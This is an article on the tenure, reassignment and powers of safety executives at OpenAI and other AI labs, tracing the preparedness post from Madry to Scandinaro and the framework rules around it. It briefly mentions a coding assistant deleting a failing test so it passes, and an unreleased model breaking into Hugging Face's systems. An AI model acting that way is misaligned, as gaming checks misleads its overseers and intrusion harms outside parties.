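# Tenure, turnover and reassignment of safety executives at frontier AI labs

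## The safety posts at AI companies and how to count time in them

A safety executive at an artificial intelligence (AI) company is the senior employee who leads its work on preparedness, alignment or safety, whatever their title. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, often called frontier labs because they build the most capable AI systems, have all had one. Some of these posts have changed hands within a year, while others have been vacant for months or been moved into research departments. Journalists and former employees have taken this turnover as a sign of how much the companies prioritize safety. Whether they are right depends partly on what each executive could do and how long they held the post, and press reports are often vague about both.

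### Why the companies created the posts

The posts at OpenAI and Anthropic go back to 2023. In July of that year, OpenAI and other leading labs made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. In October, OpenAI announced its preparedness team in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, as part of its contribution to the British government's upcoming AI Safety Summit. The company expected future models to carry "increasingly severe risks" and wanted to know, among other things, what a thief could do with a stolen model.

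OpenAI already had a team, Superalignment, working on how to keep AI systems smarter than people under control. In its statement for the summit, OpenAI said it was adding another team because people might misuse capable models, which is a different problem from aligning a superintelligent one, and because there was not yet much evidence about the size of the danger. Aleksander Madry (2023), the new team's first head, explained its creation in his talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* by saying, "In academia, you start a committee; in industry, you start a team." He also said that the field had little science to draw on, and that anyone who declares a risk not yet real needs very good grounds.

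In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic set out how it would assess and reduce catastrophic risks and promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the policy the first framework of its kind and count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Such a framework requires someone to be responsible for the ongoing work of running tests, writing reports and revising thresholds.

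### What each kind of post covers

Preparedness means measuring and forecasting severe risks from a company's models and planning the protections needed against them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) includes a sample test that illustrates the daily work. Contestants in a hacking competition use a version of ChatGPT that can run commands on a vulnerable machine, and the team measures how much their scores improve. A large gain would mean that the model gives attackers real help.

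Alignment is work to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For example, a coding assistant told to make a failing test pass may delete the test. An alignment researcher would change the training so that the model fixes the program instead, then check that this behavior carries over to tasks that weren't in its training.

Safety systems is OpenAI's name for the teams that make released models safe to use. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, these teams are responsible for safely deploying the company's best models. A typical task would be to build a filter that recognises when a user is trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, and blocks the answer.

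Responsible scaling is Anthropic's term, and the responsible scaling officer works mainly on the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the policy, the officer's duties include checking that major contracts, such as a partnership to deploy a model, are consistent with it.

The boundaries between these jobs are loosely defined. Madry described a spectrum with safety systems at one end, dealing with people who exploit OpenAI's own products, and Superalignment at the other, dealing with harm done by AI systems themselves. Preparedness covered the rest, which he described as bad people doing bad things with AI, but that is hard to distinguish from the work of safety systems. In practice, preparedness has concentrated on the most severe harms and on models still in development, but much of one executive's work can still move to another without a change in either's title.

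One executive also does not represent a company's whole safety effort. Zico Kolter, who became chair of the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee in 2024, described the company's safety groups during the court battle between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in separate teams for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, the written rules for model behaviour, and investigations.

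### Advising, deciding and blocking

Suppose a company plans to release a model on a Thursday. On Tuesday, its head of preparedness learns from a late round of tests that the model can break into reasonably well-defended computer networks from start to finish without human help. She thinks the company should delay the release.

If her post is advisory, she reports the finding and recommends a delay to whoever decides. The rules allow the chief executive either to agree or to accept the risk and release the model on Thursday. This is how OpenAI works under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. OpenAI has divided the roles this way since 2023. The leadership may also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so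 the model could still go out on Thursday if the group had not met. The framework has a fast track for sudden findings, but it only speeds up the advice. When OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in late 2025, the duties, as copied on The Rundown AI's job board, included an adviser's task, making sure that test results "inform launch decisions".

If a safety executive's post includes the power to decide on releases, the company cannot release a model without her approval. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares this power with the chief executive, and the two must make the final decision together.

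A blocking power is the right to stop a release that someone else has approved. At OpenAI, the directors hold this power. The Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), and the company's 2025 framework also allows the board to reverse a decision by management. The head of preparedness in the example would have to get her finding to the directors within two days, possibly over the chief executive's objections, and then persuade them to overrule him.

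These powers differ most visibly when the post is vacant in the week of a release. An empty advisory or blocking post doesn't stop the release, but an empty deciding post delays it until the company names a stand-in.

Press coverage has confused the safety team's powers with the board's from the start. The title of SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) attributes the veto to the team, but according to the article itself, the board holds it.

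An adviser can still have more influence than the word suggests, because OpenAI attaches consequences to test results. A model that reaches the level the company calls High in an area such as cybersecurity must have adequate safeguards before release, so whoever establishes that a model has reached that level considerably narrows the chief executive's options. The options narrow less if the finding is open to argument, and there is some room for argument here. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The same document lists the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. Proposing a change is also a form of advice, but it can affect many later releases.

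All of this concerns formal authority, meaning what written policy lets the post-holder decide, recommend or block. Practical authority is what she can actually bring about through her staff, her access and the chief executive's backing. Either can exceed the other. A head of preparedness with a purely advisory role could stop a release planned for Thursday with a phone call if her chief executive has never gone against her. Another might have a full right of approval but so few staff that the decisive test would not run until the following week. Practical authority therefore depends partly on resources, which the leadership controls at OpenAI. The leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group.

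Formal authority is fairly easy to study from outside because the companies publish their policies. Practical authority is harder to study because there is little evidence beyond what insiders choose to tell. A former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and politics, that at one point only one person in a safety role there was "empowered at all". That may be accurate, but it is one anonymous person's opinion, and no document could confirm it.

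### Counting time in post

Time in post runs from the announced start of a role to the reported end of its duties. Those duties can end before the public hears of it, and well before the person leaves the company.

A reassignment, meaning a move to another job in the same company, ends a tenure even if the person stays for years and still occasionally advises on the old subject. An interim holder counts but is marked as interim, because someone filling in during a search has a different standing from someone the company chose for the job. Months in which a post exists, or its duties remain, with nobody named to it count as a vacancy, not as part of anyone's tenure. A person still in post has an unfinished tenure, so 14 months served so far means "at least 14 months" and is not equivalent to a finished tenure of 14 months.

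Precision is limited. When the sources give only months, a tenure from February to July may have lasted anything from four months to six.

Counting from when an executive joined the company, rather than from when they took the safety post, can change the length of tenure more than any rounding does. Johannes Heidecke's departure as OpenAI's head of safety systems became public in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that he had been in that role for two years. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* cited his LinkedIn profile as showing that he joined the company in 2021. He had therefore spent about 24 months in the post and between four and a half and five and a half years at the company. A study of turnover needs the time in post, because it measures how long the same person held the job,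 although time at the company is a better guide to how well he knew the organisation.

### Weaknesses of the public record

Companies announce appointments more readily than they announce when those appointments end, and even start dates can be unclear. OpenAI announced its preparedness team, led by Madry, in October 2023. Obsolete dates the team to that December, when OpenAI published the framework. By the rule above, the start is October. Using the newsletter's date would make the tenure two months too short, a serious error when a whole tenure may last less than a year.

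The end of a tenure tends to become public indirectly. In April 2025 Obsolete reported that a head of preparedness at OpenAI had revealed on LinkedIn a job change from three weeks earlier. OpenAI had never announced the previous change in the same post. A spokesperson told the newsletter that the Safety Advisory Group had been under its current chair for two months. The framework that OpenAI published that day describes the group at length but names none of its members, so outsiders cannot count their tenures.

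Other changes become public through leaked memos, and repeated coverage can make a single leak look widely confirmed. Wired first reported Heidecke's exit, based on internal messages to staff. The Next Web and Engadget both repeated Wired's account, so agreement among the three articles adds little to the reliability of a date.

Companies and news outlets sometimes disagree about whether a safety team has been disbanded. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. The Next Web added the denial a day later and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate risk areas, such as biology and cybersecurity,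 and the dispute is over whether that arrangement means the team has ended. Even in such a case, the tenure of the person in charge of the team can have a usable end date if someone reports when that person's duties stopped.

The most persistent distortion in tenure figures comes from news coverage, which reports resignations but not another year in the same job. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names four people who had left safety and ethics roles at OpenAI but, as is typical, does not list those who stayed. An average tenure calculated from such articles will be too low. In an imaginary group of five safety executives, three leave after 6, 9 and 12 months, and two are still in post after 30 and 36. The three who left served 9 months on average. The average for all five is 18.6 months so far, and it rises with every month the remaining two stay.

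## Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's first head of preparedness

Aleksander Madry led OpenAI's preparedness team for about nine months, from October 2023 to July 2024, and then worked in another job at the company for almost two more years. OpenAI did not publicly announce the move, and the news came out through employees. The company and its critics have described the move very differently.

### Building the team

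Madry was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he directed the Center for Deployable Machine Learning. He was on leave from MIT when OpenAI announced the preparedness team. The technology news site DIGIT reported at the time that, according to his LinkedIn profile, he had worked full-time at OpenAI for about six months.

The team seems to have started small. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people worried about AI risk, an OpenAI colleague writing as leopold named two early members besides Madry, "Tejal and Kevin", and urged readers to apply. The post described preparedness as the company's main team for assessing catastrophic risk, which would also write OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

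One reader asked whether anyone in senior management would listen if the team concluded that OpenAI should stop its research, and later complained of getting no answer. Another replied that paying people to study the dangers was good in itself, and that competitors would carry on even if OpenAI stopped. The first reader still saw little use in safety staff who could not slow the company down. They were arguing about how much authority the team would have, but in October 2023 OpenAI had not yet published the rules defining it.

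Early on, the team searched for dangers that nobody at OpenAI had thought of. The company ran a public contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse of AI, partly to find recruits, and offered each of ten winners $25,000 in credits for its models. Hundreds of people entered. The winning scenarios included tampering with the doses of a patient's medicine and breaking into radio frequencies to crash planes. OpenAI found that about 70% of entrants emphasized its models' power to help malicious people persuade others, and it began studying persuasion.

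Madry also represented OpenAI in Washington. In the *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), written for a December 6 Senate forum on AI, he told senators that his team was driving the company's work on catastrophic risk. Twelve days later OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework.

### From a test result to a decision

The framework covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI sorted them into four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy or improve itself without human help.

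The team was to begin by testing each model in the most dangerous form it could produce, with no safeguards and sometimes with extra training for a particular kind of misuse. It would then repeat the tests with safeguards in place, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. It would run these tests before, during and after training, and again whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

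The team used the results to propose a rating of low, medium, high or critical in each category. For biological weapons, a low rating meant that a model offered no more help than textbooks and search engines, and a medium rating meant that it gave meaningful help to experts. A high rating meant that it could enable someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a known threat. A critical rating meant that it could enable almost anyone to do so.

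OpenAI would release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that rating was high or lower. If a model rated high without safeguards, the company also had to tighten its security to prevent anyone from stealing the model and running it without the safeguards.

The ratings involved much judgment. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative because the science was young, and most of the test pass marks in its published sample scorecard were placeholders such as "X%". A head of preparedness who reported a high rating could therefore expect colleagues to question it.

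Each month the team was to send its findings, forecasts and recommended protections to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. The group's chair, who made its final decisions, would forward each case to the leadership with a draft of possible next steps, copying the board and the preparedness team. As under the 2025 version, the chief executive would then decide, and the board could overrule that decision.

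OpenAI illustrated the process with an invented case. A monthly report rates a newly trained model high for persuasion, meaning it could sway opinion across a country. The chair of the advisory group accepts the evidence, and the preparedness team works out safeguards with other teams. The leadership agrees with the rating and the plan, and the board lets the decision stand. Further tests show that the safeguards reduce the risk to medium, an outside auditor confirms this, and the company approves the release.

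In a second example, the team discovers a more effective way of prompting models and forecasts that the next model will reach the "critical" risk level in cybersecurity within six months. The team asks for the case to be fast-tracked, and the chief executive agrees to stop training that model until the safeguards are ready. In both examples, everyone accepts the team's finding. OpenAI gave no example in which the chief executive rejects it, though the authority of the head of preparedness would matter most in that situation.

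### What the head could and could not do

The head of preparedness could not block a release. The framework assigned duties to the preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board, but gave the head of the team no separate power. Madry's team could not order an outside audit either. The advisory group scheduled audits, and the leadership or the board could request one.

The rules prohibited the release of any model the team rated high even with its safeguards, whatever the chief executive wanted. This did not amount to a veto for Madry, because in OpenAI's own example the rating also went to the leadership for a final decision, as did any proposed change to the framework. The ban would have helped him only after the chief executive had accepted his finding or the board had stepped in.

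The post did give Madry a way to reach the board. The monthly report went to the directors as well as to the chief executive, so Altman could not easily keep a worrying result from them. In a Bloomberg article carried by The Edge Singapore, Madry described a slightly longer route, in which his team would report to the advisory group, which would send recommendations to Altman and the board. Either way, the directors would hear of the problem and had the power to act on it. It is uncertain how readily they would have used that power. The previous board had ousted Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and the company overhauled the board.

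OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its original members included Altman, Madry and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. At that stage the committee made recommendations to the full board, so the seat gave Madry another way to reach the directors, but only in an advisory role. He lost the preparedness post about two months later.

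### The reassignment

In the week of July 15, 2024, OpenAI's leadership told employees that Madry would take on a "bigger role within the research organization". He would do fundamental work on reasoning, the ability of models to work through problems in steps. The Information first reported the change on July 23, under a headline that described it as a removal. A person who had seen the internal announcement told the publication that the new job appeared much less prominent than the old one.

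In a story carried by NBC Connecticut, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, CNBC soon confirmed through its own sources that OpenAI had removed Madry from the post. The company told CNBC that he would still do core AI safety work. In a post on X that Tuesday, Altman wrote that Madry was working on a new and very important research project, Kaur and Biswas reported for Reuters. A company spokesperson repeated the phrase about a bigger role. Madry did not immediately respond to Reuters.

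Madry lost one job and got another, but people disagree about whether the new one was a step up. OpenAI's phrase is hard to test because the company did not explain how the role was bigger, and Altman did not describe the project. A research job can be very important to a company's future and still give its holder less say over whether a model is safe to release. The unnamed person's view also has a weakness, since it rests on how the job looked in a staff announcement, before Madry had had much time to do it.

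OpenAI also explained Madry's new job more fully than why it took him off the old one. Altman came closest to giving a reason when he said the new leaders were taking over preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work". That may well have been the motive, as the boundaries between the company's safety teams had been blurred from the start. But Altman could have merged the teams and still kept Madry in charge of preparedness within a larger safety group.

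Early reports differed on who had replaced him. Kaur's Reuters article, *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*, named only Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher who would manage much of the team's work. Altman named two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, who was in charge of safety systems. These accounts are consistent if Candela and Weng took over responsibility for the team while Patwardhan ran it from day to day. Obsolete later described Candela's and Patwardhan's roles in this way. Patwardhan was almost certainly the "Tejal" of the 2023 recruiting post, which would mean she had been on the team from the beginning.

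Candela counts as Madry's successor because he later described himself on LinkedIn as a former head of preparedness. Kaur and Biswas wrote that Candela and Weng would take over "in the meanwhile", which might suggest a temporary arrangement, but the phrase was the reporters' own, not a quotation from Altman.

### The senators' letter

On July 22, a group of Democratic senators sent Altman a letter about safety at OpenAI. They asked what the company was doing to meet its public commitments, how it measured its progress, and how it identified and reduced cybersecurity threats. They wanted answers by August 13. OpenAI had reassigned Madry less than a week before the letter, and several news reports mentioned the two events together.

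The timing does not show that either event caused the other. OpenAI reassigned Madry before the senators sent their letter, so the letter could have led to the reassignment only if the company knew it was coming. The senators wrote the day before The Information published its story, so they could have been reacting to the reassignment only if someone had told them about it privately. A joint letter with detailed questions also usually takes more than a few days to prepare.

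They also had plenty of other reasons to write. In May, OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team after both its leaders announced they were leaving. In June, current and former employees had published an open letter warning that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. NBC Connecticut's story on Madry's move also described mounting controversy around OpenAI that summer, including reports that American antitrust agencies were about to investigate the company. Almost any personnel change at OpenAI that summer would have come shortly before or after some outside criticism. Wider trouble over safety at the company may have contributed to both the reassignment and their letter, but showing this would take evidence about the decisions themselves, such as internal messages from before the move.

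### How much influence Madry had

A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry was the only person in a safety role at OpenAI who had been "empowered at all", and considered his reassignment particularly alarming for that reason. The remark must refer to practical authority, because the post was advisory on paper.

Madry plausibly had more influence than the written rules gave him. He reported to the directors every month if the company followed its framework, and he sat on a committee with the chief executive. The Information called him a onetime ally of Altman. If his influence came from that relationship, it would not have passed automatically to the next head of preparedness, even if the written duties stayed the same.

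The word "only" is harder to accept. Weng and John Schulman, who led alignment work, sat on the same committee as Madry in the summer of 2024. Taken literally, the remark means that neither had any real power, yet Altman gave Weng a share of Madry's job. He might have chosen her because he expected less resistance from her, but there is no public evidence of that. The former employee also gave no date beyond "a certain point", and spoke to Obsolete about nine months after the move.

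Another former employee told Obsolete that OpenAI compartmentalized details of its safety procedures so much that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. In that case, a senior colleague could easily overestimate Madry's influence or miss someone else's.

OpenAI's account does not directly contradict the remark, because the company described Madry's next job and the former employee described his influence in the old one. He could have moved to an important research project and continued some safety work there, yet left nobody of equal standing to argue for caution before a release. The best evidence of his influence would be a launch that he had delayed or changed, or one that went ahead over his objections. Obsolete's source gave no such example, and OpenAI's general statements about his new role do not include one. The remark is therefore better evidence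 of how one colleague saw the loss than of how much power OpenAI lost.

### Departure and return

Madry remained at OpenAI for about 22 months after the reassignment, more than twice as long as he had led preparedness. In May 2026 he announced that he was leaving for a new venture on the economic implications of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a summary of a report by The Verge. By then he had worked at the company full-time for about three years. He had not been head of preparedness since July 2024, though headlines about his resignation could give the impression that he still held the post.

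He was away for only about five months. On October 23, 2026, La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported that he was returning to OpenAI to work with Pachocki. His return suggests that the reassignment had not caused a lasting break with the company's leadership, though he may still have objected to it in 2024. Working with the chief scientist is different from heading a safety team, so his return does not add to his nine months as head of preparedness.

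## Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and the ten-month vacancy

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela led preparedness at OpenAI for about eight months, from Madry's reassignment in July 2024 to late March 2025. The company then left the post empty until February 2026. It gave the governance side of the job to the Safety Advisory Group, divided the technical side among several teams, and published a new Preparedness Framework that did not include a head of preparedness.

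### Candela's time in the post

Before joining OpenAI, Candela worked at Facebook for about ten years and then at LinkedIn. At Facebook, he founded the applied machine learning team and later led the technical strategy for responsible AI. In OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), a recorded company event, he recalled joining the company for a small project on how people interact with AI, within the safety systems team. OpenAI then asked him to help with preparedness. He liked that the team designed tests for dangers that other people discussed mostly from instinct.

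Only Reuters' phrase "in the meanwhile" suggests that Candela's appointment was temporary. OpenAI's biography of him for the event gives his old title as Head of Preparedness, with no qualifier. He therefore counts as a full holder of the post, though he at first shared responsibility with Weng, who stayed at OpenAI until November 2024.

His dates are less certain than his title. Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, a recruiting site's page that appears to copy his LinkedIn profile, lists him as head of preparedness from March 2024, which would add four months to his tenure. But Madry held the post until July, and Candela left LinkedIn in March, so the profile probably dates the role from when he joined OpenAI.

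According to his LinkedIn post of April 14, 2025, his tenure ended around March 24. His duties may have shrunk earlier, since he said at the event that he had been "wrapping up" his stint on preparedness at the end of 2024, and somebody else was chairing the Safety Advisory Group by mid-February. Counting only to the end of 2024 would make his tenure about five months. The March date is firmer because he tied it to the start of a new job.

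According to the Stackforce page, Candela led the writing of the second Preparedness Framework and chaired the Safety Advisory Group. His team produced every system card, the document in which OpenAI describes a model's tests and risks. If so, he had more influence over releases than his title suggests, since he managed the people who gathered the evidence and chaired the committee that judged it. The arrangement had a weakness, because a committee is less likely to find fault with a report from its own chair's team.

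Safety reports could be late even with him there. In February 2025, as Obsolete pointed out, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, but published the safety report only weeks later.

### Why he left and what he did next

Candela says he asked for the change. He had been a manager since 2009 and felt he no longer understood the technical work he was discussing in meetings. When Altman offered him a bigger role, he asked to be an intern instead. He spent about three months with OpenAI's health team, where he helped test how well models answer medical questions. He had not written code for work in 11 years, and his first contributions were to the documentation.

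He told this story as OpenAI's head of recruiting, at an event meant to attract applicants, where he was unlikely to air a grievance. Still, his account is specific, and no other public account contradicts it. It also makes his case quite different from that of Madry, whom the leadership moved for reasons it never fully explained. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework and would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity". There is no public sign that he later had a role in preparedness. Stackforce lists him as head of recruiting from June 2025 to February 2026, and then as a member of OpenAI's technical staff.

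### A committee in place of a head

An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that the company had recently restructured its safety organization and consolidated "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for two months. The spokesperson said she effectively ran all the governance work, including decisions on which protections a model needed. Several teams shared the rest of the preparedness work, such as measuring what models can do and building safeguards.

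OpenAI had created the group in 2023, but now it no longer had a head of preparedness working beside it.

The spokesperson said the group's leadership rotates in one-year terms to balance continuity of knowledge with "fresh and timely perspectives". OpenAI did not mention two other arguments for rotation. A chair who has approved the same tests for years may stop questioning them, and rotation makes the system less dependent on one person's relationship with the chief executive, such as Madry's with Altman.

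One argument against yearly rotation is that OpenAI's leadership picks the members and the chair, and may reappoint members when their year is up. An adviser who hopes for another term therefore has a reason not to oppose the chief executive too often. Another is that a year is short for this kind of work. A chair who warned that a dangerous capability was 18 months away could be gone before anyone could check the forecast.

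The framework's rotation rule is looser than the spokesperson made it sound. The one-year terms apply to members, while the chair's role is only "expected to rotate", with no period given. Under this wording, the leadership could keep a chair for years if it liked them, or replace them after a few months if it found them difficult.

Rotation seems reasonable for a committee that reviews other people's evidence, but it is less suited to the technical work, where someone has to decide which tests to build for models that do not exist yet and then stay long enough to build them. After Candela left, no single executive was publicly responsible for that work. OpenAI seems to have recognized this as a problem, since in December 2025 it advertised for one person to lead the framework's technical strategy.

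### Who decides under the 2025 framework

OpenAI published the second version of the framework on April 15, 2025, shortly after Obsolete had asked about Candela. The new version tracked three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. It also dropped the Low and Medium ratings, leaving only High and Critical.

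Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that might help a novice make a known biological weapon. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group may decide whether the model has reached the High level or ask for slower, more thorough work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.

If the model has reached High, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could still happen, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the protections work, or find them inadequate and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these requests to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

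The chief executive then decides, as before, and the board can overrule him or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also demand reports from the leadership.

The advisory group decides a few things itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a particular harm could occur. It also decides whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear, and when to ask for the more thorough tests. These may be its most important powers, because they come early. If the group rules that a model isn't covered, the chief executive never receives a recommendation about it.

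OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework does not mention a head of preparedness. The 2023 version put the preparedness team in charge of safety drills and reports to the advisory group. The new version does not say which team writes the reports, and it gives the drills a lower priority. The closest equivalent to the old post is an unnamed "safety organization leader", who shares oversight of the framework with the advisory group. This title may refer to the head of safety systems.

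The 2025 version also drops the monthly report to the directors, which was Madry's most dependable way of reaching the board. The committee has "visibility into processes" and must ask for anything further, which works only if the directors know what to ask for. However, any employee may now request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive material, so a chief executive who overruled the group would find it harder to hide that from staff.

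OpenAI also replaced a fixed limit, which required a rating of medium or lower before release, with a judgment about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It said its old method of repeating the capability tests on the model with safeguards in place was flawed. That is a fair criticism, since a model that refuses to help a tester may still help a determined attacker. But a safety executive can defend a fixed limit more easily than a judgment, especially against a chief executive who wants to release the model.

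Another new clause could weaken an argument for delay. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's.

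Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "overall happy" with the update but accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. OpenAI had earlier promised to test models given extra training in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. The 2025 text mentions such training only as an example of what to do when the company plans to release a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or retrain it.

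### The vacancy and the models released during it

The post was vacant for between ten and eleven months, from about March 24, 2025 until February 2026, when OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. The vacancy lasted longer than either Madry or Candela had held the job.

For most of that time, OpenAI did not describe the post as vacant, but said that a committee and several teams had replaced the head. By that account, the vacancy began only with the December advertisement and lasted less than three months. The ten-month count is better for comparing tenures, because the duties remained throughout and nobody held the title.

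OpenAI released many of its most important models in those months. GPT-4.1 came out on April 14, the day of Candela's LinkedIn post, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini followed two days later. In July the company released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer and was the first product OpenAI treated as High for biological risk. GPT-5 came out in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December.

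OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model and so did not need one. Under the framework published the next day, the Safety Advisory Group would decide unclear cases, so a head of preparedness would have had no formal say. OpenAI was also late to publish its report on Deep Research while Candela was in the post, which is another reason not to blame the vacancy for GPT-4.1's missing system card.

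The same caution applies to a Financial Times report from early April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The vacancy was then less than three weeks old, so it is very unlikely to have caused the change. OpenAI disputed the description and told Obsolete that its practices were still rigorous.

The work was growing. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a short item for Bloomberg, reported on December 10 that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a high risk. OpenAI was also setting up a Frontier Risk Council of outside security specialists to advise its teams. Later that month, it advertised for a new head of preparedness.

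### Later changes to the rules

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document refers readers to the 2025 text for details of how OpenAI decides on releases.

This framework again mentions the head of preparedness, who was missing from the 2025 version, as one of several people who may propose changes to it. The legal department oversees those changes. Important ones go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which supervises these risks for European purposes. Manipulation also returned as a risk category, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework.

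A bigger revision was under way by August. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite.

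OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, announced that Astra had reached that level and linked to the 2025 version. For a Critical model, that version required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training in August and described stricter safeguards in its blog posts. It does not appear to have published a third version by early December 2026, so the 2025 division of powers probably still applies.

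### The directors' committee

When the board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees were also members: Madry, Weng, John Schulman, Pachocki and the head of security, Matt Knight. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. In September Zico Kolter became chair and Altman left the committee. OpenAI declined to comment when Obsolete asked about the change.

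By April 2025, according to Obsolete, Knight and Pachocki were the only original committee members still in the same or similar jobs at OpenAI. That count must cover only the five employee members, since Altman was still chief executive. The other three, who led preparedness, safety systems and alignment, had changed jobs or left in less than eleven months. Candela is not known to have taken over Madry's seat.

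The 2025 framework describes the committee as a part of the board that gets its information from the leadership. The committee's own resources therefore matter a good deal. In November 2025, during the vacancy, Fortune (2025) quoted a prominent critic of OpenAI who was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's group, particularly if it could hire staff.

The committee gained technical expertise in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined it. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and contributed to the method of training models on human feedback. He also worked on AI safety and standards in government. If a director with that background receives a Safeguards Report, he can question it without relying on the company's staff to interpret it.

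### Agarwal's departure

Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026. Axios called her a former leader of AI safety teams at the company and did not mention the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear whether she still chaired it. If she took over in mid-February 2025 and served one year, she stepped down around the time OpenAI filled the preparedness post. If she instead stayed until she left the company, she served about 17 months, and OpenAI's leadership had let her continue past the one-year term its spokesperson had described.

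OpenAI does not appear to have publicly named a successor, so outsiders do not know who chaired the group in August 2026, when the company had to judge whether Astra was its first Critical model.

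## The 2025 search, Dylan Scandinaro and the disputed end of the preparedness team

In late December 2025, nine months after Candela left the post, OpenAI said it was looking for a new head of preparedness. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and he led the team for just under six months. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. OpenAI denied this, but by then Scandinaro had reportedly moved to another job in the company.

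### The advertisement

Altman publicized the search on X on December 27. He wrote that AI models were starting to present "some real challenges" and that OpenAI needed to understand better how people could abuse them. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) lists Altman's concerns as cybersecurity, biology, systems that can improve themselves, and users' mental health. He also warned that the job would be stressful and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

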